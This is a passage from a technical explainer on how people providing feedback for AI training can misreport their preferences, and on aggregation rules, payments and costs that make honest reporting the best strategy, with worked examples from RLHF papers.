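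NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and a manipulator may face an easier one. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) studied rules with at least four outcomes that treat all outcomes alike. Under the same assumption of random rankings, they found that a person can look for a useful lie by randomly reordering four neighbouring outcomes in their ranking. The chance of success shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of people and outcomes grow, so computational difficulty doesn't make every useful lie hard to find.

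Mossel and Rácz later removed the condition that the rule treat all outcomes alike, so the result also covers systems with fixed restrictions. Their example is a search engine in child-safe mode, which can't return adult pages however highly they rank. A developer who rules out some answers before counting people's preferences is also using a rule that treats outcomes differently.

The difficulty of finding a successful lie could still offer some protection. Friedgut and colleagues observe that real votes may be far from random, and that a small minority of voters might account for most of the successful lies while the rest can't find one efficiently. But computational difficulty offers little protection when there are few outcomes, because a person who knows the rule and the other reports can try every possible ranking. There are six rankings of "refuse", "warn" and "answer", and 362,880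 rankings of nine candidate answers, which a computer can check quickly if the rule is easy to run.

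## Which restrictions on preferences, or uses of chance, make honesty possible?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any ranking of three or more outcomes and do not use chance. A developer who knows something about the shape of people's preferences, or who is willing to use chance, can find strategyproof rules that take account of more than one person.

### Medians on one scale

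Each person has one ideal setting on the bluntness dial and likes other settings less the further they are from it on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof for these preferences, and the simplest is to choose the median.

The five ideals were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the median is 5. If the person at 8 reports 10, the median is still 5. That person can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 8. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either. To push the result above 5, someone whose ideal is 5 or lower would have to report more than 5 and would end up worse off.

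If each person's loss equals the distance from their ideal, the median also minimizes the total loss, so strategyproofness doesn't reduce total welfare. But the median can be far from what a minority wants. When three people want 0 and two want 10, the median is 0.

Moulin's other rules soften this by adding fixed ballots to the count. Four fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bring the median of all nine numbers to 4, which is also the average of the five people's ideals. Nobody can change the fixed ballots, so honesty is still the best strategy. If the developer puts all four at 3 instead, the dial stays at 3 unless all five people want it higher or all five want it lower. Moulin proved that these are the only strategyproof rules based on reported ideals that treat everyone alike and never pick a setting when everyone prefers another.

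### Several scales at once

Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended this result to several scales in 1993. If a developer takes the median on each scale separately, such as bluntness and length, honesty remains the best strategy under two conditions. First, a person's ideal on one scale must not depend on the settings of the others, which rules out someone who wants bluntness only in short answers. Second, the assistant must be able to combine any setting on one scale with any setting on the others.

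Many choices about an assistant violate the second condition. For example, three people may disagree about how to divide the ten sentences that an answer has room for.

| | Explanation | Caveats | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's ideal | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2's ideal | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Person 3's ideal | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The medians add up to only four sentences, so the developer needs a further step, such as scaling them up to 5, 5 and 0. Person 1 can then gain by asking for ten sentences of explanation and no caveats. The medians become 2, 1 and 0, which scale up to about 6.7, 3.3 and 0. This is closer to person 1's ideal. The lie works because every sentence taken from the caveats makes room for explanation. If the developer could set the amounts independently, person 1 would gain nothing by understating the number of caveats they want.

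For yes-or-no choices, *Aggregation* describes a counterpart of the median called voting by committees. The assistant adopts a behaviour if a large enough group, fixed in advance, wants it. If people's opinion of each behaviour doesn't depend on which other behaviours the assistant has, these are the only strategyproof rules under which every combination of behaviours can win. The textbook notes that labelers' preferences often don't meet this condition, because a more helpful answer may also carry more risk.

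Voting by committees can also produce an outcome that everyone would like to change. Suppose an assistant could cite sources, ask follow-up questions and end with a summary. Each of three people values a different one of these behaviours at 3 and the other two at −1 each. Two people oppose each behaviour, so under majority vote the assistant adopts none. This is worth 0 to each person, while adopting all three would be worth 1 to each.

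### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in their approximately strategyproof method for RLHF. As in their earlier examples, each labeler's preferences take the form of weights on an answer's features. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make that labeler's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
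2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are still plausible given the limited data. The set is wide for features that hardly varied in the pairs the labeler saw.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median on each feature. Do this for every possible combination, and collect all the resulting medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour with the highest score.

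Suppose warmth is the only feature, running from −1 for cold to 1 for warm, and three labelers have estimated weights of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.2, the median lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Warmth is then good even in the worst case, so the algorithm sets it to 1. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.4, the median lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Full warmth might then do harm, so the algorithm chooses 0, a neutral tone.

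The second labeler can prevent this by exaggerating. If they choose the warmer answer more consistently than they honestly would, their estimated weight might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The lowest plausible median then becomes 0.4 and the algorithm chooses full warmth, which is worth 0.3 to this labeler instead of 0. Without uncertainty, exaggerating would not help, because the algorithm would set each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The algorithm is therefore exactly strategyproof when it has everyone's reported weights, and approximately strategyproof when it has to estimate them.

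That guarantee requires the model to be able to reach every combination of average feature values within their ranges, so that the reachable combinations form a box. Suppose instead that the model has only two answers, one warm and one detailed, and that the three labelers weight warmth and detail at (1, 0.6), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1). The medians are 0.5 for warmth and 0.6 for detail, so the detailed answer wins. If the first labeler, who prefers the warm answer, claims not to care about detail, the median for detail drops to 0.1 and the warm answer wins. The box assumption also lets the algorithm avoid the impossibility result for strategyproof RLHF, because the proof of that result gives each answer its own feature and lets the model choose only one answer.

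### What the two bounds guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more from misreporting than

C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

- n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, d the number of features and k the number of labelers.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, which the developer can choose.
- κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the ways the model could behave. It is large if the model could differ in features that the labeler's pairs hardly varied.
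- C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, d or k.

The bound on the gain halves when each labeler makes four times as many comparisons, but the constant C grows exponentially with the strength of preferences. If the best answer can be worth 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, C includes a factor of about 150 in the proof. With 15 features and 57 comparisons per person, roughly the size of a dataset of chatbot comparisons described below, the square root alone exceeds 0.5. The bound is too loose to rule out a substantial gain at that scale.

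The second bound limits the loss of average welfare, compared with the best the model could do:

C √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the behaviour that would be best for the group, using the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The constants may differ from those in the first bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the bound also holds if labelers exaggerate as in the warmth example, since they have no reason to reverse a preference.

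The second term comes from errors in estimating people's weights. It is multiplied by k, so the number of comparisons per labeler has to grow faster than the square of the number of labelers. With 10 features and 100 labelers, bringing this term down to 0.1 would take about ten million comparisons from each labeler, even if C and κ* were 1 and the logarithm were left out. The algorithm might do well with far fewer, but its designers offer only proofs, with no experiments.

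The first term is meant to cover the gap between the median and the average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. However, the proof relies on the median of people's weights approaching the average in a large group, which is true of symmetrical distributions but not of skewed ones. If each of the three people who disagreed about sources, questions and summaries is replaced with a hundred people of the same tastes, the median weight for each behaviour is still −1 while the average is 1/3. The algorithm adopts no behaviour and every person loses 1, however many people the developer adds in this way. The welfare bound therefore also requires the median preference on each feature to be close to the average.

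### Strategyproof rules as menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues, building on a 1990 result by Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each person, the other people's reports determine a menu of outcomes and the rule picks that person's favourite from it.

On the bluntness dial, the person who prefers 8 shares the system with people who report 2, 4, 5 and 6. Under the median rule, this person's report can move the result only between 4 and 5, and an honest report gives 5, the closest they can get to 8. Under the average, their report can move the result between 3.4 and 5.4. An honest report gives 5, but reporting 10 gives 5.4, so they have a reason to lie.

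This test can check a given rule but doesn't show how to find one, because the same outcome has to be each person's favourite from their own menu. When outcomes can be lotteries, theorists still have no explicit list of the rules that pass this test.

Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore narrow their focus to separate votes on questions with two possible answers. These votes are strategyproof if people value the answer to each question independently of the answers to the others. The developer can use a simple majority or any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous choice always wins. For instance, a simple majority might settle questions of tone, while an answer on a dangerous subject might need two-thirds of the vote.

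These rules rely on independence between questions, which usually holds because an assistant's answer to one question usually doesn't limit its answer to another. They don't need the features of an answer to be independent of each other, which warmth and detail were not.

### Drawing a person by lot

Random dictatorship needs no assumption about the shape of preferences. A person's report matters only if the draw picks them, and then an honest report gives them their favourite outcome. For the nine people who disagreed about household chemicals, the AI system would refuse with probability 4/9, answer without a warning with probability 3/9 and answer with a warning with probability 2/9.

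The draw gives little weight to compromises. Suppose each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0. Always giving a warning would be worth 0.92 on average, while the draw is worth 0.58. The median does better here because it selects the warning. All nine people have single-peaked preferences on a scale from refusing through warning to answering freely, and the middle person wants a warning.

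If people's values simply add up across questions, a developer can draw a new person for each question without changing anyone's expected welfare. The assistant then gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can achieve the same result, with no draw at all:

1. Estimate each person's weights and work out how the assistant would behave if it served only that person.
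2. Average these ideal behaviours, giving each person the chance they would have had in the draw.
3. Solve for the one set of model weights whose answers, which vary at random, have the same average effect on the features.

The match is in expected welfare over all questions, so the odds on a particular question can differ from the vote's. If the average requires complete certainty on some questions, a model can come as close to certainty as the developer likes without reaching it. The chances must also be fixed before people report their preferences, or people could lie to improve their own chances.

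### The cost on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights from choices between two options, then measured how much welfare random dictatorship lost on their four datasets. In their calculation, tossing a coin on every question gives zero welfare.

| Choices about | Average majority margin (percentage points) | Welfare lost by the lottery | Choices the weights predict correctly |
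|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

A margin of 60 points means people split 80 to 20. On such a question, the lottery gives the majority's answer 80 percent of the time. If that answer is the better one for the group, the lottery achieves 60 percent of the possible gain over a coin toss. The losses in the table are smaller than this suggests because majorities tend to be larger on questions where the group has more at stake.

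The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The estimated weights correctly predicted only 60 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, which is little better than chance. Noisy estimates can make people look more divided than they are. The chatbot figure comes from 2,387 people, but it depends on reducing each answer to 15 features.

A loss of 26 percent is hard to justify if few people would misreport anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. On the other hand, when people chose almost without randomness, the lottery spread welfare more evenly than either standard RLHF or the behaviour with the highest average.

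Part of the loss in welfare comes from ignoring how strongly people feel. In the example of sources, questions and summaries, majority votes are worth 0 to each person and a random dictatorship is worth 1/3, while adopting all three behaviours is worth 1. But any rule that considers how strongly people feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximising welfare subject to a limit on how badly the model may serve any one person. They don't claim that this is strategyproof, and it gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the limit. In their data, a few such people accounted for most of the loss to everyone else, so a convincing false claim of harm could have a large effect.

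### When a lottery is unacceptable

Users may not notice a lottery over tone, since language models already vary their wording between replies, but they can get around a lottery over refusals by asking again. If the assistant draws a new person each time someone asks about household chemicals, a user who asks five times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer without a warning. The four people who want refusals therefore get little from a policy that refuses four times in nine. For them, the value of one refusal depends on the assistant also refusing the next request, which breaks the assumption that values add up across questions.

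Drawing one person to decide all such questions avoids this problem, but up to seven of the nine may then get a policy other than their first choice until the next draw. They would also have to trust the developer to run the draw fairly. The four datasets can't show whether people would accept this, because participants chose between options, not between ways of deciding.

### Are preferences about AI behaviour single-peaked?

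Taking the median avoids lotteries, but it depends on people seeing the options along a common scale. That is plausible for bluntness or length, but less so for the chemicals question, where someone who finds warnings patronising might rank a full answer first, a refusal second and a warning last.

The data from Wojtowicz and colleagues bear on this only indirectly. Their main model puts each person's ideal for a feature at one end of its range, so it can't represent a wish for moderate bluntness. As a check, they added a squared term for each feature, which allows an ideal in the middle. On kidney allocation, this improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. On chatbot answers, it improved predictions for about half the participants and raised the share of correct predictions from 74.5 to 77.3 percent, but it made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall. A squared term can also put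 someone's least favourite point in the middle, so a better fit doesn't by itself show that preferences are single-peaked.

Full rankings would give a more direct test, and OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec collected them for four answers per prompt. For any one ordering of four answers along a scale, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked, so about a third of random rankings would fit. A researcher could find the scale that fits the most rankings for each prompt, then compare the share of rankings that fit with the share expected if the rankings were random.

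Discussion may help people place options on the same scale, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers questions before and after discussing an issue in depth. After discussion, more of the participants' rankings fitted a common scale, and the increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention. The polls were about public policy, not AI. If the pattern carries over, discussion would help least with politically charged questions, where people have the most reason to lie. It would also do nothing for paid comparisons or user ratings, where people usually judge alone.

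A median rule can still be useful when some people's preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose one of the nine people ranks "answer" first among the chemical policies, "refuse" second and "warn" last. That person can gain by reporting "refuse" as their favourite, which moves the median from "warn" to "refuse". The other eight still have no reason to lie, because under the median rule honesty is the best strategy for anyone with single-peaked preferences, whatever the others want or report.

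## Can payments or other costs make people report truthfully?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people care only about which outcome is chosen. If a developer can also charge people for their influence, reporting truthfully can be the best strategy for everyone, even with many outcomes and no restriction on how people value them.

### Charging for influence

Suppose three groups share an AI system and the developer has to choose between two models, X and Y. Each group reports how much money each model is worth to it.

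| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The developer picks X, which has the higher total, and then charges each group a VCG payment, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The payment equals the loss a group's report causes the other groups. Without group 1, Y would have won and given the other two groups a combined value of 5. They now get nothing, so group 1 pays 5 and gains 1 overall. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing because their reports didn't change the result.

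If group 2 falsely claims that Y is worth 6 to it, Y wins by 7 to 6. Without group 2, X would have won and been worth 6 to group 1. Y is worth a total of only 1 to the other groups, all of it to group 3. Group 2 therefore pays the difference of 5 for a model that is worth 4 to it, and would have done better to be honest.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give the general formula. If b_j(x) is the value that group j reports for outcome x, and x* is the outcome with the highest reported total, group i pays

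max over x of [sum over j ≠ i of b_j(x)] − [sum over j ≠ i of b_j(x*)].

Group i can't affect the first term, because it depends only on the other groups' reports. The group can affect only the sum of its own true value for x* and the others' reported values for x*. If it reports honestly, the developer maximises that sum, so the group can't do better by lying.

The developer can't give the money to the groups that lost, because they could then gain by exaggerating. If group 2 received part of group 1's payment, it could claim 4.9 instead of 4. X would still win, but group 1's payment would rise from 5 to 5.9.

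Park and colleagues propose such charges for labelers who report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a probability of 60 percent, and all the others give it 20 percent. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, so honest reports give the first answer one-third. If the first labeler instead claims about 87 percent, the result rises to the 60 percent they actually believe. Park and colleagues derive charges that remove the gain from such lies for a family of rules that includes the plain average. Each labeler pays according to how far their report moves the result away from the others' opinions.

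### Collusion

VCG payments don't stop groups from lying together. If groups 2 and 3 each claim that Y is worth 10 to them, Y wins by 20 to 6. Y would still win by 10 to 6 if either group's report were removed, so neither group changes the result on its own and neither pays. Together, their lies replace a model worth 6 with one that is really worth 5.

The agreement carries some risk. If group 3 backs out and reports its true value, group 2 has to pay 5. If group 2 backs out, group 3 pays 2 for something worth 1 to it. But neither group gains by backing out, because it would get Y for free either way. A single actor who had registered as both groups wouldn't have to trust a partner.

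### Charges for fine-tuning a language model

When developers train a language model on people's preferences, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from the initial model. The penalty affects which model is best, but it isn't part of any group's value, so the ordinary VCG formula leaves it out. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend the formula to include the penalty. They have in mind groups that share one model and its training cost, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city.

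Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider looks for the model that maximises the sum of the groups' average scores, each multiplied by the group's size, minus the penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. A group that prefers some answers to others and scores even the worst above zero gains by understating that worst score, whatever the other groups report. If the worst score is already zero, the group needs a different lie, and the proof covers only cases that meet a further condition, though Sun and colleagues argue that most do.

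For example, suppose two groups of one person each share a model that starts out giving answers A and B equally often. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 scores them the other way round. If both report honestly, their scores cancel out and the model doesn't change. If group 1 instead scores B at 0, the trained model gives answer A 62 percent of the time, assuming the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty with a weight of 1.

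To work out group 1's payment, let W(θ) be the value of model θ to all the other groups, minus the penalty for θ. If θ* is the model that the provider trains on everyone's reports, and θ′ is the best model without group 1, then group 1 pays

W(θ′) − W(θ*).

| | Honest report | B reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answer A | 50% | 62% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Payment by group 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
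| Value minus payment | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The lie still gets group 1 a model it likes better, but the group's payment rises by more than the model's value to it. Sun and colleagues prove that under this formula no group gains by misreporting its scores or its size, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. They also show that for the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. The formula doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF because that method's objective depends only on the worst-off labeler and isn't a sum over groups.

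In practice, the reward model that the provider uses may differ slightly from the one that a group reports. If the two differ by at most ε on every answer, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With an ε of 0.05, this limit is 0.1 per member, which is more than the 0.06 that group 1 gained by lying when there was no charge. The bound offers protection only if ε is much smaller, but a learned reward model can be very inaccurate on unusual answers.

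The charges are also expensive to compute. The provider has to find the best model without each group in turn, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can search among the intermediate models saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects those models, so the guarantee of honesty no longer holds strictly.
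- The provider can run the extra trainings but stop them early. Since a group's report doesn't affect the run that leaves it out, honesty remains the best strategy. However, the main model may then serve the other groups better than the half-trained one does, and the formula would require the provider to pay the group.

### A test with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested their payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. In one task, a simulated group that valued harmlessness shared an assistant with one that valued humour. In a second task, which involved summaries of Reddit posts, one group cared about faithfulness and the other about general quality. The sizes of the two groups were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

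The researchers trained one model for each of the two reward models, then blended the trained models in various proportions. They looked for the best choice within this small set instead of training a new model for every combination of reports.

The researchers tested two ways of lying. A group could overstate its size, which takes no knowledge of the other group. Or it could exaggerate its own scores and subtract part of the other group's, for example by reporting 1.5 times harmlessness minus 0.5 times humour. The earlier labeler who cared about brevity lied in a similar way by pretending to dislike warmth. Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but once the researchers subtracted the payments, honest reporting left the group best off in every case they showed.

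The experiment supports the claim that crude lies can change a real model enough to benefit the groups that tell them. It is weaker evidence that payments would make people honest, because the groups were simulated with formulas and the theorem already implied that honesty would serve them best. If a provider built the candidate models from the groups' reports, a group could also influence the result by lying to change which models are on the list.

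### When the developer can't find the best model

VCG payments make honesty the best strategy only if the developer finds the outcome with the highest total. When a search can miss it, a group may gain by a lie that steers the search to a better result. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that no one can reliably find the best of all possible replies, or of all possible models. Their alternative, MOSAIC, is an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply:

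1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies, with instructions to try to mention the advertisers.
2. Each advertiser scores every candidate.
3. The system draws one reply at random. A reply has better odds if its total score is higher, or if the platform's ordinary model would have been more likely to write it.
4. Each advertiser pays according to how much its scores changed those odds at the others' expense.

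The odds in the third step are the best possible for the available candidates, given a penalty for departing from the ordinary model. Reporting truthfully is therefore the best strategy even with only a few candidates. More candidates bring the reply closer to what an ideal search would produce.

Soumalias and colleagues tested their auction, MOSAIC, in 1,250 simulations with two advertisers each. In one, a user asked how to learn an instrument online, and the reply recommended both a company that gives music lessons and one that sells instruments. With 20 candidate replies, the results came close to the estimated optimum. Advertisers gained on average even after paying, but MOSAIC can't guarantee a gain in every auction. A reply can harm an advertiser whether or not the advertiser takes part, for example by sending customers to a rival. Soumalias and colleagues show that no optimal auction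 that makes truthful reporting the best strategy can also ensure that everyone gains from joining.

### Paying labelers for effort

All these charges are meant to stop people from steering a model. Other payment schemes are meant to solve a different problem, getting labelers to read the answers carefully. An and Du treat both as part of designing data collection, along with choosing which comparisons to ask for.

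The simplest approach is to pay for quality. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016) proposes a payment that rises with a labeler's effort and drops to zero below a minimum. This is hard to apply to matters of taste, where the developer has no correct answer to check against, so some schemes compare labelers with each other. A plain bonus for agreement would reward two people who always click the left-hand answer, so designers look for ways to make blind agreement less profitable. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a scheme by Shnayder and colleagues in which nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Honesty also pays more than any stable pattern in which people's answers don't depend on what they think.

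Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, apply this approach to RLHF. Their scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is designed to reward both effort and truthfulness in pairwise comparisons. They define three properties a good scheme should have, but write only that they "hope to prove" theirs can have them.

Even a scheme with all these properties might not stop a labeler who cares about the finished model from lying. Someone who would lose a 10-cent bonus by giving a false answer will still lie if moving the model their way is worth 50 cents to them. Labelers who agree on false answers in advance may even collect the bonuses, because their answers match.

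Developers can't use bonuses for ordinary users who rate answers for free. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose filtering out careless users instead. They show users answers from two models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. The method removes noise, but it can also filter out careful users with unusual tastes. It would also miss a user who answers most comparisons honestly and lies on the few that matter to their cause.

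### Costly work in place of money

People can also lose something by lying when no payments are involved. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people work and then acts for all of them. The people get the benefits of their own work, so anyone who pretends to want something else has to do work that benefits them less.

Fickinger and colleagues write β for how much a person cares about the results of their own work, compared with what the robot does later. Let M be the most that the robot's behaviour can be worth to anyone, and γ the smallest loss that anyone suffers by choosing something other than their favourite. Honesty is the best strategy under every aggregation rule if

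β > M/γ.

A lie costs at least βγ and can gain at most M, so it can't pay. (Fickinger and colleagues define M as the most a single step can be worth. If the robot acts over many steps, M has to cover the total, and people have to care correspondingly more about their own work.)

The condition is demanding because it has to cover every rule. A much weaker condition is enough for the bluntness dial, where five people's settings are averaged. Suppose each person first uses the assistant at a setting they choose, and the developer then makes the average of those settings the shared default. If the person whose ideal is 8 exaggerates by choosing 10, the default moves only 0.4 points closer to their ideal, and their assistant is 2 points too blunt during the trial. Honesty is the best strategy for all five if β is more than 1/5. But if the trial lasts a week and the default a year, β is only about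 0.02, and people can do better by exaggerating.

People have less reason to vote falsely if they must act on the false preference many times. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that each person operates T times. The robot counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote, then performs the action with the most votes. Someone who wants to cast a false vote has to make a worse choice in about half of the rounds. If the robot's final action is worth at most C to anyone, and each person's second choice is worse than their favourite by more than ε, honesty is the best strategy when T is greater than 2C/ε. If C is 3 and ε is 1, seven rounds are enough.

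Smaller costs can still prevent some lies. Suppose three people vote on three options, with a random draw if each option gets one vote, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two people vote for this voter's second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a draw worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice is worth 0.4, so the voter does better by lying. But if the voter also receives the value of whichever option they vote for, an honest vote is worth 0.83 and the lie 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that costly voting of this kind reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can benefit the voter from 1/3 to 1/9.

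But in their simulation of two people and a robot on a small grid, the person who could lie became honest only when β exceeded 100. Even when people are honest, their choices also reveal too little about their preferences. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action is best for the pair, but neither will choose it. To learn people's full rankings, Fickinger and colleagues let each person benefit from an action only once, so that each works down their ranking. Their method then picks an action at random half the time, so its welfare guarantee is weak.

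With a chatbot, the effort people put in can reveal only their preferences about their own use. People who want the assistant to refuse other users' questions about household chemicals give up nothing by saying so. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation could make people more truthful, and that the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks in 2016 would not have done so from their work accounts. But people may also hide sincere, unpopular opinions when their employers can see them.

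### Who can afford to be honest?

VCG chooses the outcome for which people are willing to pay the most in total, and what they are willing to pay depends on how much money they have. Fickinger and colleagues make the same point about voting systems in which people buy influence. Suppose group 2 in the example of models X and Y is poor, and a dollar matters twice as much to it as to the other groups. The total benefit to the groups is then 9 from Y and 6 from X, but VCG still chooses X because the groups are willing to pay more for it in total.

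Bids in money give the rich more influence. Sun and colleagues instead put everyone's scores on a common scale, so a rich group can't simply report larger numbers. But the payments may still fail to deter a rich group from lying. If group 1 in their setting is rich enough that money matters only half as much to it, the lie about answer B gains it 0.06 in value and costs it the equivalent of less than 0.05 in extra payments.

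Most people would also refuse to pay to give feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot rarely left hearts even though doing so was free. Park and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF doesn't usually impose such charges, and suggest that governments could tax labelers or companies could deduct the charge from their pay. A deduction is more practical. A developer could offer every participant in a consultation the same fee and subtract the VCG payment from it. The fee wouldn't affect anyone's incentives because it wouldn't depend on their report. But participants would have to put a price on each outcome, and honest people would lose part of the fee whenever their opinion changed the result to one that was worse for the others overall, which many would see as a fine for having the wrong opinion.

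Charges are easier to imagine for companies that share a fine-tuned model or advertisers that already pay for attention, but the people who read the model's answers may then have no bid. In MOSAIC, the user's interest counts only through the penalty for departing from the platform's ordinary model, and the platform sets the size of that penalty.

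## Does one misreport matter among millions, and does capping influence help?

Payments make lying expensive, but in a large group a lie may not be worth telling even without them, because one report among millions hardly changes the result.

### One report among many

If n people each name a number and the developer takes the average, one person can move the result by at most the range of the scale divided by n. On the bluntness dial, which runs from 0 to 10, that is 2 points in a group of five and 0.00001 points in a group of a million.

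In a vote between two options, one person's vote decides the result only if the others are tied. When n other people each vote either way with equal probability, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πn)). If opinion leans even slightly to one side, the chance falls much faster as the group grows.

| Other voters | Chance of a tie, opinion at 50–50 | Chance of a tie, opinion at 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 11% |
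| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | less than 1 in 10⁸⁹ |

The last column applies to a voter who knows how opinion is split. A voter who thinks support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent should put the chance of a tie among a million others at about one in 100,000.

No one has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options. In a plurality vote among three, a person can gain by not voting for their favourite, but only if the other two options are nearly tied.

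Dilution reduces what each person can gain by lying, but not the combined effect of many people lying. If 500,000 out of a million people exaggerate their bluntness setting by 2 points, the average rises by 1 point, even though each of them moves it by only two-millionths of a point.

### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the idea of dilution into a formal criterion. As before, let t be a person's true preferences, m a misreport and R the others' reports. The others' reports are now independent random draws from some distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. A rule f is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero, all groups beyond a certain size satisfy

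E[u(f(t, R))] ≥ E[u(f(m, R))] − ε,

where E stands for the average over the others' possible reports. Approximate strategyproofness is stricter because its inequality has to hold for each set of reports separately.

An absurd rule shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an assistant refuses a certain request if an even number of people vote for refusal, and answers it if the number is odd. Every vote changes the result, so anyone who knew all the other votes could always get their way. But the rule is still strategyproof in the large, because someone in a large group who knows only the general state of opinion can't tell whether the others' count is odd or even, and so has almost nothing to gain by lying.

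Azevedo and Budish prove that a rule that treats everyone alike meets their criterion if no one ever prefers another person's outcome to their own. The possible gain from lying then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of people. People who share one model all get the same outcome, so they can't envy each other. The theorem therefore covers almost any way of combining their reports, including plurality and the Borda count, so the criterion can't help a developer choose between them.

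Evidence about misreporting in large groups is more informative when each person receives something separate. In an auction where winners pay what they bid, a bidder saves money by bidding low, no matter how many others take part. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government securities auctions that found considerable underbidding when winners paid their own bids, but hardly any when all winners paid the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders. This is some evidence that people stop misreporting when they have little influence, although professional bidders may calculate more carefully than chatbot users.

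### When the crowd is smaller than it looks

A chatbot may have millions of users, but few of them give feedback on any particular subject. If users left ratings as often as users of Meta's chatbot left hearts, 50,000 messages on a subject would yield about 50 ratings. In a group of 50, one person can move the average on the bluntness dial by 0.2 points and has an 11 percent chance of deciding an evenly split vote. Developers who pay for comparisons usually have only one labeler judge each pair, although the reward model also learns from similar pairs. In one experiment, a single user's ratings changed a model's answers to other people.

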